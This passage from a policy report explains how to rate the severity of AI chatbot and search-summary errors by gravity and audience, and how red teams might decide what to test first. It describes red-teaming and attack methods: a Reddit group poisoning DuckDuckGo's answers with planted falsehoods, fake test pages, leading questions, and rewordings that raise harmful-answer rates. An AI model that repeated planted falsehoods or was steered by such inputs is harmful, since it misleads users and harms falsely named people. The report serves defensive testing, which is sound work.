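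The Digital Services Act takes more account of how information spreads. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* announced that ChatGPT now counts as a very large online search engine under that law. It is the first AI chatbot to do so, as Hajdari (2026) reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. The Commission made the decision on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has to comply by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. The threshold is an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU. The new duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. The duties include risk assessments, risk reduction measures, independent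 audits and data access.

The law counts users of search engines and platforms differently. A search engine's active users are people who submit a query and see the results. A platform's active users also include people who only see what others have posted. Someone who sees a ChatGPT screenshot on X therefore counts as a user of X but not of ChatGPT.

This count only decides whether the stricter rules apply. Once they do, the company has to assess its service's effects on elections and public debate. It also has to consider how the risks change when illegal content, or content that breaks its own terms, spreads quickly and widely. A false accusation may be illegal, and although a wrong voting deadline usually isn't, it can still belong in the assessment because of its effect on an election. A recital, part of the law's explanatory introduction, suggests asking whether a harm could affect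 many people and how hard it would be to reverse, which match the UN's criteria of scope and irremediability.

European law still has no formula for severity. Malgieri and Santos (2025), in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, found that EU laws describe much the same thing in at least four ways, including "risks of harm" and "negative effects". They also argue that impact assessments often rely on words too vague to measure anything, such as "gravity" and "magnitude". A company therefore has to define its own severity grades and explain them.

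### Is the wider audience "effectively infinite"?

Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) argue for leaving the wider audience out altogether. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, written for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, they propose a way to measure a model's reach, which they define as the number of people who interact with it directly. This includes someone who types a question but not someone who only reads an AI-written article. Including indirect exposure, they argue, would make reach "effectively infinite", because every internet user could count as within reach of every major model.

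The argument works for classifying models. Suppose one model has 5 million users in the EU and another has 100 million, and each user's AI-written emails, posts and documents reach 100 people a month. If those exposures were spread at random across the EU's 450 million people, the first model would reach about 300 million of them and the second nearly all. A 20-fold difference in users would shrink to a 1.5-fold difference in reach, so reach would hardly help a regulator tell the two models apart.

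The wider audience for a single error is usually much smaller than the whole population, and its size varies far more. The parking-permit error gets 8,000 further exposures in the original example, while a screenshot from a celebrity can get 10 million, and an assessor needs to know that difference.

Counting only direct users can also give absurd results for a single error. If a publisher asks a model to write a news alert and sends it to 500,000 phones, there is one direct user. Röttger and colleagues recognise a related problem with APIs, where one customer may run a chatbot that millions of people use. They would have the company that runs the chatbot report its users too. But that adds only people who type into the chatbot, so the alert's readers would still not be counted.

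The best reasons for counting only direct users are practical. Regulators need figures that companies can report every month, and most companies already know how many people use their models, but they can't count screenshots in private messages. For a single error, though, an assessor can give a range for the unknown audience, which is more informative than treating it as zero.

The phrase "effectively infinite" is closest to true for an error that people keep copying, because nobody can follow a false reference through every paper, summary and model that repeats it. An assessor can still set a limit, for example by counting only people who see a traceable copy within a year, and state that limit next to the rating.

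Röttger and colleagues were also studying a different kind of harm, mainly from biases such as a slight political slant, which may barely affect one user but could shift public opinion across millions. They judge that reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but that its risks are "almost certainly materialising right now". Because they were concerned with the combined harm from all of a model's answers, their definition was not meant for rating a single wrong answer.

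### Three places to put the audience

A rating can count the number of people affected in its severity score, in its likelihood score, or on a separate axis.

The UN and the Council of Europe include the number of people affected in severity. This fits the usual definition of risk as severity combined with probability, and it lets a slight harm to a great many people count as serious. But a single severity score doesn't show why the harm was rated that way. A "high" rating may mean one ruined life or 100,000 late fees, which call for different responses.

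A rater can easily count the audience twice. Suppose the severity score for a wrong registration deadline already reflects the 445 people expected to miss it. The likelihood score should then cover only the chance that the model makes the error. If that chance is 30%, the expected number of people who miss the deadline is about 134. A rater who raises the likelihood score because many people ask about deadlines has counted those people again.

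With a separate axis, as in Microsoft's table, the rating shows both how serious the harm is and how many people it affects. Staff can update the number as an error spreads without debating again how bad a lost vote is. But they need a rule for combining the two scores into one grade, or each team will invent its own.

The third option is to treat a large audience as making harm more likely. A larger audience does raise the chance that somebody is hurt, but a likelihood score can't show how many people are hurt, because a probability can't go above 100%. If each viewer has a chance *p* of coming to harm, the chance that at least one of *N* viewers does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For the registration deadline, *p* is about one in 2,000. With 10,000 viewers, the chance that someone misses the deadline is 99.3%, and with 10 million it is practically 100%, but the expected number of people who miss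 it rises from 5 to 5,000.

For most errors, a separate axis for audience size is the clearest choice. Counting the audience as part of likelihood works better when one reader can do all the damage, such as by attacking a falsely accused person.

### Why multiplying scores misleads

Many organisations rate two factors from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores. A framework from SCSP, a US technology-policy think tank, lets users score the impact and likelihood of an AI system's benefit this way and compare the resulting magnitude with the system's harms.

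Multiplying a gravity score by an audience score can misrank errors, because the scores show only order. A 4 is worse than a 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Suppose one error kills one person and scores 5 for gravity and 1 for audience, for a product of 5. Another error costs a few thousand people a small fee and scores 2 for gravity and 3 for audience, for a product of 6, so it is rated worse than the error that killed someone.

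If the company had labelled the same five levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the death would score 16 and the fee 8. The errors and the order of the levels would be the same, but the ranking would reverse. A ranking that depends on arbitrary labels isn't a good basis for deciding what to fix first.

Bands based on powers of ten avoid this because one extra point always means ten times as many people, or ten times as much harm to each of them. Adding the points is then equivalent to multiplying the real quantities, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

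For the number of people harmed, one person scores 0, ten people score 1, a hundred score 2 and so on. A one in ten chance of harming one person scores −1. Numbers in between go to the nearest band, so anything from about 32 to 316 people scores 2. The scale for gravity could look like this:

| Points | Harm to one person |
|---|---|
| 0 | A moment of confusion |
| 1 | A small late fee or an upset stomach |
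| 2 | A week's lost wages |
| 3 | A lost vote |
| 4 | A lost job |
| 5 | A permanent injury or a ruined reputation |
| 6 | Death |

These points are illustrative and contain judgements that many people would reject. The table treats one death as equal to 1,000 lost votes or 100,000 upset stomachs. Malgieri and Santos describe a basic disagreement between business scholars, some of whom think anything can be quantified, and human rights scholars, who are reluctant to put numbers on rights. But multiplying scores from 1 to 5 also makes such comparisons. It treats a death as five times as bad as the mildest harm, a ratio few people would defend if they saw it written down. With powers of ten, critics can at least see which comparison they disagree with.

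Rounding makes the totals less precise. Each score can be too high or too low by a factor of about three, so a total can be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. A one-point difference between two errors may therefore be due to rounding alone. A two-point difference is too large for that, but it can still come from a poor estimate.

### A minimum grade for grave harm

Adding points can still rank a viral joke above a lethal answer if enough people try the joke and only one person gets the lethal answer. Microsoft's *Identify potential harms* discusses a similar choice for an imaginary kitchen assistant that might often give cooking times that are too short, which could make people ill, and might occasionally give someone a recipe for a lethal poison. Microsoft suggests that a team may decide the poison has the higher impact, even though it is likely to be far rarer. It also accepts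 that setting such priorities can be subjective.

Setting a minimum grade in advance means nobody has to decide the question under pressure. For example, an answer could get the top grade, however many people see it, if a person who followed it would probably die or suffer a permanent injury. This agrees with the UN's view that gravity alone can make a harm severe.

The phrase "a person who followed it" keeps the rule narrow. A wrong museum opening time could in theory lead to a fatal car crash on a second trip, but following the answer wouldn't normally kill anyone. Without this limit, almost every error would qualify for the top grade, making it useless.

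The strongest objection to a minimum grade is that it can move effort away from the errors that do the most total harm. It could, for example, put a lethal answer ahead of a joke recipe that is expected to do ten times as much harm. One reason to work on the lethal answer first is that the estimate for a rare, grave error is usually very uncertain, and a single report seldom means the error happened only once. If the model has given the answer to 1,000 people and each has a one in 1,000 chance of dying, the expected number of deaths is one, not the one-thousandth you would get by counting a single user.

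The other reason is that nobody can compensate the person who dies, whereas a company can refund a late fee. Some people will still prefer to minimise total harm, which is reasonable when the grave outcome is extremely unlikely. A company can partly accommodate them by using the minimum grade to decide which errors someone must look at today, and the points to decide how much money to spend on each.

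Vulnerable groups need their own gravity score as well as their own harm estimate. Undercooked chicken, for example, gives most people an upset stomach but can put a frail person in hospital. *A Human Rights Based Approach to Impact Assessment*, guidance from the business advisory organisation BSR, recommends ranking AI risks by severity with an emphasis on vulnerable groups.

### Four errors, rated

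The next table applies these rules to four invented errors. A total of 2 or less is low, 3 or 4 is moderate, 5 or 6 is high, and 7 or more is critical.

| Error | Audience | Expected number harmed | Points for number | Points for gravity | Total | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal dose of a medicine, given in a private chat | 1 | 0.001 | −3 | 6 | 3 | Critical (minimum grade) |
| Absurd recipe that goes viral | 10 million | 1,000 | 3 | 1 | 4 | Moderate |
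| Wrong voter registration deadline | 120,000 | 445 | 3 | 3 | 6 | High |
| False accusation of a serious crime | 50,000 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 | High |

The lethal dose has the lowest total because the example assumes that 999 in 1,000 users would notice the mistake, perhaps by reading the label. Without the minimum grade, the lethal dose would rank below a recipe that nearly every viewer laughs at and that gives an upset stomach to the one in 10,000 who tries it.

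The deadline error is the private-chat example from the worked estimate, where 20,000 people asked and 100,000 saw a shared answer. Its audience is about a hundredth the size of the recipe's, but it has the highest total because far more of its readers are harmed and each loses more.

The false accusation has one victim, and its 50,000 viewers matter only because any of them might harm that person. If only 50 strangers had seen it, the chance of serious harm might be one in ten, which would lower the total to 4, but the total could stay at 5 if those 50 viewers were the victim's colleagues.

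A rater who counted every viewer as a victim would get very different results. The accusation would total 10, the recipe and the deadline 8 each, and the lethal dose 6. The lethal dose would then rank last, and the recipe would be rated critical.

### Potential reach and actual reach

The number of people affected can mean those an error has already harmed or those it could harm. The UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework's *Severe Human Rights Impact* includes both, defining scope as the number of people who "are or could be affected". The two numbers serve different purposes, because under the Guiding Principles a company should prevent or reduce potential harm and put right harm that has happened. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm*, a framework from a research centre at Georgetown University, records the two kinds of harm separately for a similar reason.

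Before release, an assessor can estimate only *potential reach*, best expressed as a range of audience sizes with their probabilities. *Actual reach* is the number of people who have seen the error, and it determines how many need a correction, a refund or an apology.

This distinction helps in deciding whether the same error should get a different grade when more people see it. Suppose a public reply bot gives two people the same wrong registration deadline on the same day, and one reply gets 44 views while the other gets a million.

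There is a good case for grading the two replies alike. The model made the same mistake in both, and which one spread was largely chance. If only the famous reply gets a high grade, staff will fix the errors that happened to become public and ignore others that are equally dangerous. Philosophers discuss the same problem as *moral luck*. For example, two drivers drive equally badly and run a red light, but only one hits a pedestrian.

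The case for treating the two replies differently is equally good. If one viewer in 2,000 misses a deadline, the first reply will probably harm nobody and the second will harm about 500 people. Those 500 need help, and it would be strange to tell them their case is no more serious than a reply almost nobody saw.

Both arguments are right, but about different things, so it makes sense to give two grades. The grade for the flaw depends on potential reach, so it is the same for both replies, and it determines how urgently the company fixes the model. The grade for the incident depends on actual reach, so it differs between them, and it determines how much work goes into corrections and remedies. Malgieri and Santos make a similar legal distinction between assessments before a possible violation, which aim to prevent it, and judgements afterwards, when courts also consider whether the company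 took precautions.

An error's spread can also show that the original estimate was too low. Suppose the company expected one shared answer in 10,000 to reach a million people. If users shared 1,000 answers, the chance that at least one would reach that many people was about 10%, so the company may have been unlucky. If they shared only ten, the chance was 0.1%, so the estimate for this type of error was probably too low and the grade for the flaw should rise as well.

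The minimum grade should apply to the flaw even if no one has been harmed. If one user notices that the model has recommended a lethal dose, the next person who asks could still get the same answer and follow it.

### Who answers for the people who share?

Developers can reasonably say that they didn't post the screenshot. The user chose to share it, the platform chose to recommend it, and the developer may have warned the user to check the answer. If companies had to answer for everything people do with their products, their responsibility might have no limit.

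The Guiding Principles distinguish three ways a company can be involved in a harm. It can cause the harm, contribute to it, or do neither but have its products linked to the harm through another party. A company that caused or contributed to a harm should help put it right. If there is only a link, the company isn't responsible for the harm itself, but it should use whatever influence it has to stop the harm from happening again.

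A company can still be responsible for harm that depends on another person's choice. The United Nations guide gives marketing sugary food and drink to children as an example of contributing to harm, even though the children or their parents decide what to buy. In another of its examples, a company is only linked to the harm when a hospital uses medical scans to identify female foetuses for abortion. The guide was written for businesses in general, so applying it to screenshots takes some judgement.

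BSR's *A Human Rights Based Approach to Risk Mitigation* applies these ideas to generative AI and treats responsibility as a spectrum. A company contributes to a harm if it facilitates, enables or incentivises it, so product design matters. A bot that posts a false accusation in a public thread comes close to causing the harm alone. A chatbot whose share button produces a neat image without the warning makes the error easier to spread. A developer whose user retypes a private answer has done less to spread the error, but its model still produced the false claim.

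The severity rating also depends on what the sharer changed. Grok's developer was responsible for the false ballot deadlines in 2024, but not for the stronger claim an Instagram user added in the caption. If someone crops out a request for fiction, or forges the whole answer, the developer has made no factual error.

This doesn't establish legal liability, which depends mostly on national law, but it does help determine who should pay for a remedy. It shouldn't change the severity grade, because someone who misses a deadline after seeing a screenshot has lost as much as someone who misses it after asking the chatbot. Raters can record the developer's responsibility in a separate field.

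Reducing the harm estimate because others share the blame can also lead to bad decisions. In the original parking-permit example, the error does £3,900 of harm, of which £900 falls on people who saw a shared answer. If preventing the error costs £3,500, it is worth doing. A developer who left out the £900 because users did the sharing would count only £3,000 and leave the error in place. The users who shared the answer couldn't have fixed the model, and most probably didn't know the date was wrong.

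## Deciding what red teams test first

Severity grades help only with errors that someone has already found or imagined. Before release, a red team has to decide which questions to ask the model, and a plan based on famous past mistakes can miss the errors that do the most harm.

### A ranking rule

A team can rank test areas by how much harm each day of testing is likely to prevent:

priority = H × P(find) × P(fix) ÷ cost

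*H* is the expected harm from an error type over the coming year if nobody tests for it. It should be lower if the model might not make the error at all. *P(find)* is the chance that testing finds the error if it exists, and *P(fix)* is the chance that a fix then works. The cost is measured in days of work.

Suppose a red team has to choose whether to test odd food questions typed into a search engine or medicine dose questions asked in a private chat first. Odd food questions sometimes produce absurd recipes that millions of people share. A wrong dose can kill someone even if only the user sees the answer.

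All the numbers in this example are invented. On the severity scale with powers of ten, an upset stomach (1 point) counts as 10 units of harm and a death (6 points) as 1,000,000. The team expects two absurd recipes to go viral in a year and each give 1,000 people an upset stomach, which makes 20,000 units. It also expects 200 million questions about doses, with one lethal answer per million questions and one death per 1,000 lethal answers. That comes to 0.2 deaths, or 200,000 units.

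| | Odd food questions | Doses, random tests | Doses, targeted tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm (H) | 20,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Chance of finding the error | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.4 |
| Chance that a fix works | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cost in days | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Harm prevented per day | 800 | 50 | 2,000 |

Wrong doses do ten times as much harm as errors on the food questions, but random tests for wrong doses rank far lower because they would almost never find one. That is a reason to design better tests, such as ones that concentrate on medicines whose safe and lethal doses are close together. A company with a minimum grade for grave harm may also want to reserve some testing days for lethal errors, whatever their score.

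The words "if nobody tests for it" matter because users report some errors without a red team. The company may hear about an error in a viral recipe within a day, and a fix can then stop the model from repeating it. But a lethal dose that only one person saw may stay in the product for months.

Red teams usually find the most errors in their first days of testing an area. If every ten days of food testing finds half of the remaining errors, the second ten days prevent 400 units of harm a day and the third ten prevent 200. Recalculating the ranking every week or two is therefore better than finishing one area before starting the next.

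The chance that a fix works is easy to overestimate. After the Guardian found misleading AI Overviews about liver tests, the exact searches it had highlighted stopped producing summaries. But slightly reworded searches still brought up the disputed answers for some time, according to PrimeTel's *Google retreats on AI health summaries following accuracy alarm*.

### The errors people share

In May 2024 Google introduced AI Overviews to everyone in the United States, and screenshots of strange answers soon spread on social media. One overview relied on a satirical article to answer "How many rocks should I eat?" Another suggested using glue to make cheese stick to pizza.

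*AI Overviews*, Google's account of the episode, says that "practically no one" had asked the rocks question before the screenshots went viral. Hardly any serious pages discuss eating rocks, but a geological software company had republished the satirical article on its website, so the search system found it. Google had tested the feature with red teams, samples of typical searches and a share of live traffic, but a sample of typical searches would almost never include such a rare question.

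Google found violations of its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an overview. Those policies cover harmful or obscene content, and a wrong opening time wouldn't break them, so the figure isn't an error rate, though it is sometimes mistaken for one. Counting unique queries also gives a question one person asked the same weight as a question a million people asked. Google also had an obvious interest in making the problem look small.

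Google reported a "very large number" of faked screenshots, including some showing dangerous advice about leaving dogs in cars and smoking while pregnant. A red team that copied its test list from social media without checking the screenshots would spend part of its time on errors the product never made.

Even genuine screenshots give a distorted picture, because users pick the strangest answers from an enormous number. Suppose a search summary gives a million people a wrong date and 100 people an absurd answer. If users post one in five of the absurd answers but only one in 100,000 of the wrong dates, they will post 20 absurd answers and 10 wrong dates. Absurd answers then make up two-thirds of the posts but 0.01% of the errors.

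A team that knew the sharing rates could correct for this by dividing the number of posts about each kind of error by its rate. That gives 20 ÷ 0.2, or 100, for one kind and 10 ÷ 0.00001, or a million, for the other. But the rate for dull errors is very uncertain, and the estimate for an error that nobody posted is zero whatever the rate.

Many widely shared answers are jokes that few viewers believe. In June 2026, for example, DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which writes answers above the company's search results, falsely stated that Donald Trump and Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies. It cited a false article from WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026).

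Press reports linked DuckDuckGo's false answer about Donald Trump's death to r/poisonai, a Reddit group that posts absurd falsehoods hoping AI models will repeat them. The group began in January 2026 and had 45,000 subscribers, according to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*. DuckDuckGo said the tool had been "deliberately tricked" and fixed the result. The search in the published screenshot was "when did trump die of rabies", which presupposes his death.

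Few people probably believed for long that the president had died, but the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor both list the case, the latter under the title *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026). Neither entry gives the number of people who saw the story.

A much duller error probably caused more trouble. For a time, Google's top result for the non-emergency police line in Salem, Oregon, was a private citizen's phone number, and he started getting voicemails about things like erratic driving. AARP's *Your Guide to the New Google Search Results* tells the story through his wife, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell. Without that connection, the mistake might never have been reported, even though callers were failing to reach the police.

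### What incident databases leave out

Public incident databases take most of their cases from the press, so they are less systematic than they look. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six conditions for an incident to appear in one. The harm must be detectable, and somebody must recognise that AI caused it, record it and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the case must fit its definition of an incident.

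Small differences at each stage compound. An incident with a 90% chance of passing each of the six stages has a 53% chance of getting in, while one with a 50% chance at each stage has a 1.6% chance. The framework's examples of incidents likely to get in include a shocking answer from a US chatbot that goes viral and leads to a company statement.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which studied 1,331 incidents involving children, says its figures probably undercount slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot. None of its cases includes a child's own account. The databases also overrepresent large companies in English-speaking countries, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), so a team testing a product for Swahili speakers may find few relevant cases.

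The number of press reports attached to a case is a poor measure of its audience. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that one prolific contributor often submits many of the reports for the same incident in the AI Incident Database. Trends over time are also hard to interpret because, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out, reporting rises when AI attracts more attention and falls when AI failures become too ordinary to be news.

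For *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database, social media and major news sites, and kept 68 harmful conversations for which they had credible evidence and the actual text. Misinformation and fabrication made up over a third of the cases they analysed. About 76% of failures came from flaws in the model and 15% from deliberate abuse, which suggests that red teams should ask plenty of ordinary questions as well as trying to break the model.

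*RealHarm* measures harm to the company that deployed the chatbot, not to the people who used it. Damage to the company's reputation was the main harm in 87% of cases. Legal liability accounted for just over 10%, and financial loss was the main harm in only two cases. The dataset includes only public incidents, so it isn't surprising that most hurt somebody's reputation, and Le Jeune and colleagues acknowledge this bias.

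Their severity grades have the same problem. Negative coverage in major international media is enough for a high grade, while a problem that a user reported and the company ignored gets a low one. A lethal dose in a private chat could be rated low if no journalist heard about it. A red team can use the 68 conversations as test material, but the percentages and grades don't help much in estimating *H*.

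*RealHarm* is more useful for estimating the chance that a fix works. Le Jeune and colleagues ran the conversations through ten moderation systems, programs that flag harmful text. OpenAI's system caught 8 of the 68 and Microsoft's caught 33. These systems mostly can't tell whether a statement is true, so adding a general filter is a poor way to fix a wrong date.

### Looking for complaints instead of news

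Posts by ordinary users avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on a journalist finding the harm interesting. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and found about 575,000 that described AI harms. They sorted them into 12 categories and 47 subcategories.

More than 70% of the posts described harm to the person writing. The largest category was user frustration (45% of posts), followed by hallucinations and other inaccuracies (16%) and psychological distress (14%). A post could belong to several categories. Some subjects that rarely make the news appeared often, such as pay algorithms for delivery drivers.

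The counts are rough. When two researchers checked 50 of the posts the model had selected, only 70% described an AI harm. If that holds for the whole collection, about 400,000 of the 575,000 posts were relevant. Reddit's users are also younger, more often male, more American and more educated than the general public.

Rowe and colleagues suggest directing red teams towards the fastest-growing complaint categories. That could give an early warning, since posts about losing a familiar AI companion rose within days of companies withdrawing or changing models. But the number of complaints doesn't measure how severe a harm is or how much harm there is in total. Frustration draws the most complaints partly because it accompanies almost every other problem.

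Complaints also leave out people who don't know that an error harmed them. Someone who misses a voter registration deadline may blame their own memory, and a local company may lose a customer who read a false claim about it and never learn why. To find those errors, a team has to check answers against the facts instead of waiting for complaints.

### What a strange error can reveal

Viral errors are still worth studying because the fault that produces a funny answer can also produce a dangerous one. The rocks answer showed that Google's system could treat satire as fact when it found little else on a subject. Reliable material about many rare diseases is also scarce, so a system with the same fault could repeat a joke or a bad forum post about one of them and mislead a patient, without the error going viral.

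Google says it responded with more than a dozen technical changes instead of correcting answers one by one. It limited the use of satire, restricted forum posts in answers where they could mislead, and improved its detection of nonsensical questions. Such changes may well prevent errors that nobody has noticed.

A red team can describe the fault in general terms, then test it where it would do the most harm. The DuckDuckGo error came from trusting a false news page. The team could make similar pages about small companies or medicines, visible only to a test copy of the search system, and see whether the model repeats their claims. A false story about a roofing firm in Ohio is harder to check than one about a president.

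This argument justifies using viral errors as clues, but not as estimates of how common a fault is. It also doesn't help with faults that only produce unfunny errors, such as an outdated registration deadline that looks just like a correct one.

### Errors too rare for small tests

A model that makes an error once in every million answers will make about ten such errors in 10 million answers. A test of 10,000 answers has only a 1% chance of including one. A 95% chance would require testing about 3 million answers.

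If an error never appears in 10,000 test answers, its true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, by the rule of three. At that rate, it would appear about 3,000 times in 10 million answers. This limit holds only if the test questions resemble the questions people really ask.

An average error rate can be accurate and still hide most of the risky questions. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, put 5,694 safety test questions to two small models. They collected five answers to each question, then 150 in a separate run. For one of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of unsafe answers rose only from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of questions that produced at least one unsafe answer doubled from 771 to 1,554.

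A team that can't collect 150 answers to every question has to decide which questions to repeat. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a program on the results of the short run to predict which of the apparently safe questions were most likely to fail later. The top 10% of the program's ranking contained 2.5 times as many hidden failures as a random 10% would for Qwen, and 1.9 times as many for the other model, Gemma 3n E4B. Choosing questions that resembled known failures, which any team can do, worked nearly as well, with figures of 2.4 for Qwen and 1.7 for Gemma.

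Repeating a test also gives the grader more chances to make a mistake. If an automatic grader wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000, a question that gets 150 safe answers has a 14% chance of at least one false alarm. A person should therefore check the rare failures before anyone starts fixing them.

### Forecasting from small samples

A team can estimate how close a model comes to making a rare error before the error appears. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the probability that a given question produces a given bad output. When the bad output is a specific sentence, a team can calculate this probability from those the model assigns to each word, without generating thousands of answers.

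Jones and colleagues then look only at the riskiest test questions, because those predict what will happen when many more people ask. Let *p* be the probability of the bad output for the riskiest question. As the number of questions grows, *p* tends to rise in a regular way, with each tenfold increase in questions dividing −ln(*p*) by about the same factor. The researchers fit this pattern to the ten riskiest questions and extend it to larger numbers of questions.

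Suppose the riskiest question in a typical set of 100 has a one in a million chance of producing the error, and the riskiest in a set of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. If *p* is that chance, −ln(*p*) falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 again for each further tenfold increase in the number of questions gives the forecasts in the table.

| Number of questions | −ln(p) | Riskiest question's chance of producing the error |
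|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | About 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | About 1 in 60 |

A small test would have shown no errors, but the forecast suggests that somebody will eventually ask a question that quite often produces one. Jones and colleagues tested the forecasting method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

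The forecasts also helped a little in planning tests. Jones and colleagues used them to predict whether a cheap model or an expensive one would write more effective test questions for the same money. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

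The study extended its forecasts to at most 1,000 times as many questions as it had tested, and assumed that people would keep asking the same kinds of question. That assumption is a serious limit for errors that spread, because breaking news creates questions that nobody could have sampled the week before, and a viral screenshot can lead thousands of people to try a question that almost no one had asked.

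*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to measure the probability of a bad answer to each question using fewer sampled answers. The researchers alter a copy of the model so that it gives bad answers much more often, then correct for the alteration. If the altered copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular bad answer, each appearance of that answer counts as a thousandth of an appearance. This method, called importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It also worked for hallucinations, though that test used only 20 leading questions.

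If the method reduced the number of samples needed by the same factor in the dose example, 10,000 samples would be equivalent to 100,000 to 200,000 ordinary ones. The chance of finding the lethal answer would rise from 1% to between 10% and 18%, and the priority from 50 to between about 480 and 910 units a day. Dose questions could then compete with odd food questions for priority. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, so the developer can use it on a closed model but outside testers usually can't.

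For even rarer errors, the best estimation method depends on whether underestimating or overestimating the probability would do more harm. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared ways of estimating probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. An underestimate can hide a real failure, and an overestimate can lead testers to look in the wrong place. A method that tends to overestimate may therefore suit lethal errors, where missing one is worse than wasting a week of testing. They tested only very small models, so it isn't clear how well the methods work on large ones.

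### Tests for errors that spread

An answer can be safe for the person who asked and still mislead people who see a screenshot of it. Red teams can test for this by cropping the answer to its first sentence, or to what fits on a phone screen, and showing it to people who haven't seen the rest. If 5% of people who read the full answer get the date wrong, but 40% of those who see the crop do, the warning protects only direct users. This may have happened with Grok's answers about ballot deadlines in 2024. The best fix is usually to put the uncertainty in the same sentence as the claim.

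The team has to ask the same thing in many wordings to learn how often an error will repeat. In one of Angell and colleagues' examples, Llama-3.1-8B had about a one in 7 million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question, but about a one in 700 chance when given a harmless-looking rewording. That was the worst of 25 rewordings, so most would change the risk less.

Repeating one wording of a question does not replace testing others. Suppose a team asks a question in 20 wordings, ten times each, and sees no errors. If repeating a wording always gets the same answer, the 200 trials count as only 20 tests, and up to about 15% of wordings could still produce the error.

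Tests on breaking news need new questions. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes 30 questions that NPR and the company NewsGuard based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The stories all first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. The chatbots did surprisingly well, a reminder that newsworthy failures aren't typical. Full Fact words its tests as neutral questions that a reader might reasonably ask. Grok failed one of these tests by treating an AI-generated image of burning ambulances as a real scene from an arson attack in London.

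Before release, a company can also test the model on a past event, letting it search only pages published in the first few hours. The right answer to "who did it?" is often that nobody knows yet. Election dates are easier to test because officials publish the correct answers in advance. A team can check the model's answers about every state's deadlines before registration opens, and again whenever a court or legislature changes them.

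Tests that name people or companies should include private citizens and small companies as well as celebrities. One easy method is to ask whether an invented person has a criminal record, because any specific accusation would be false. Testers first need to check that no real person has the name. They should also ask questions that don't name anyone. In one *RealHarm* conversation, a user asked Meta's BlenderBot "Who is a terrorist?" and it named the Dutch politician Marietje Schaake.

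Red teams also need to try the leading questions people use to get funny answers. Straight Arrow News' *Users catch Google AI Overviews inventing fake facts* describes how users got AI Overviews to explain phrases that don't exist. Testers can invent a proverb and ask what it means, or ask when a living person died.

People who ask such questions usually know the answer is wrong, so *d* is close to zero and almost all the harm comes from copies. Testers should therefore crop out the question too and judge how believable the answer looks on its own. If someone asks when Trump died of rabies, an answer that begins "Donald Trump is alive" is hard to turn into a misleading screenshot.
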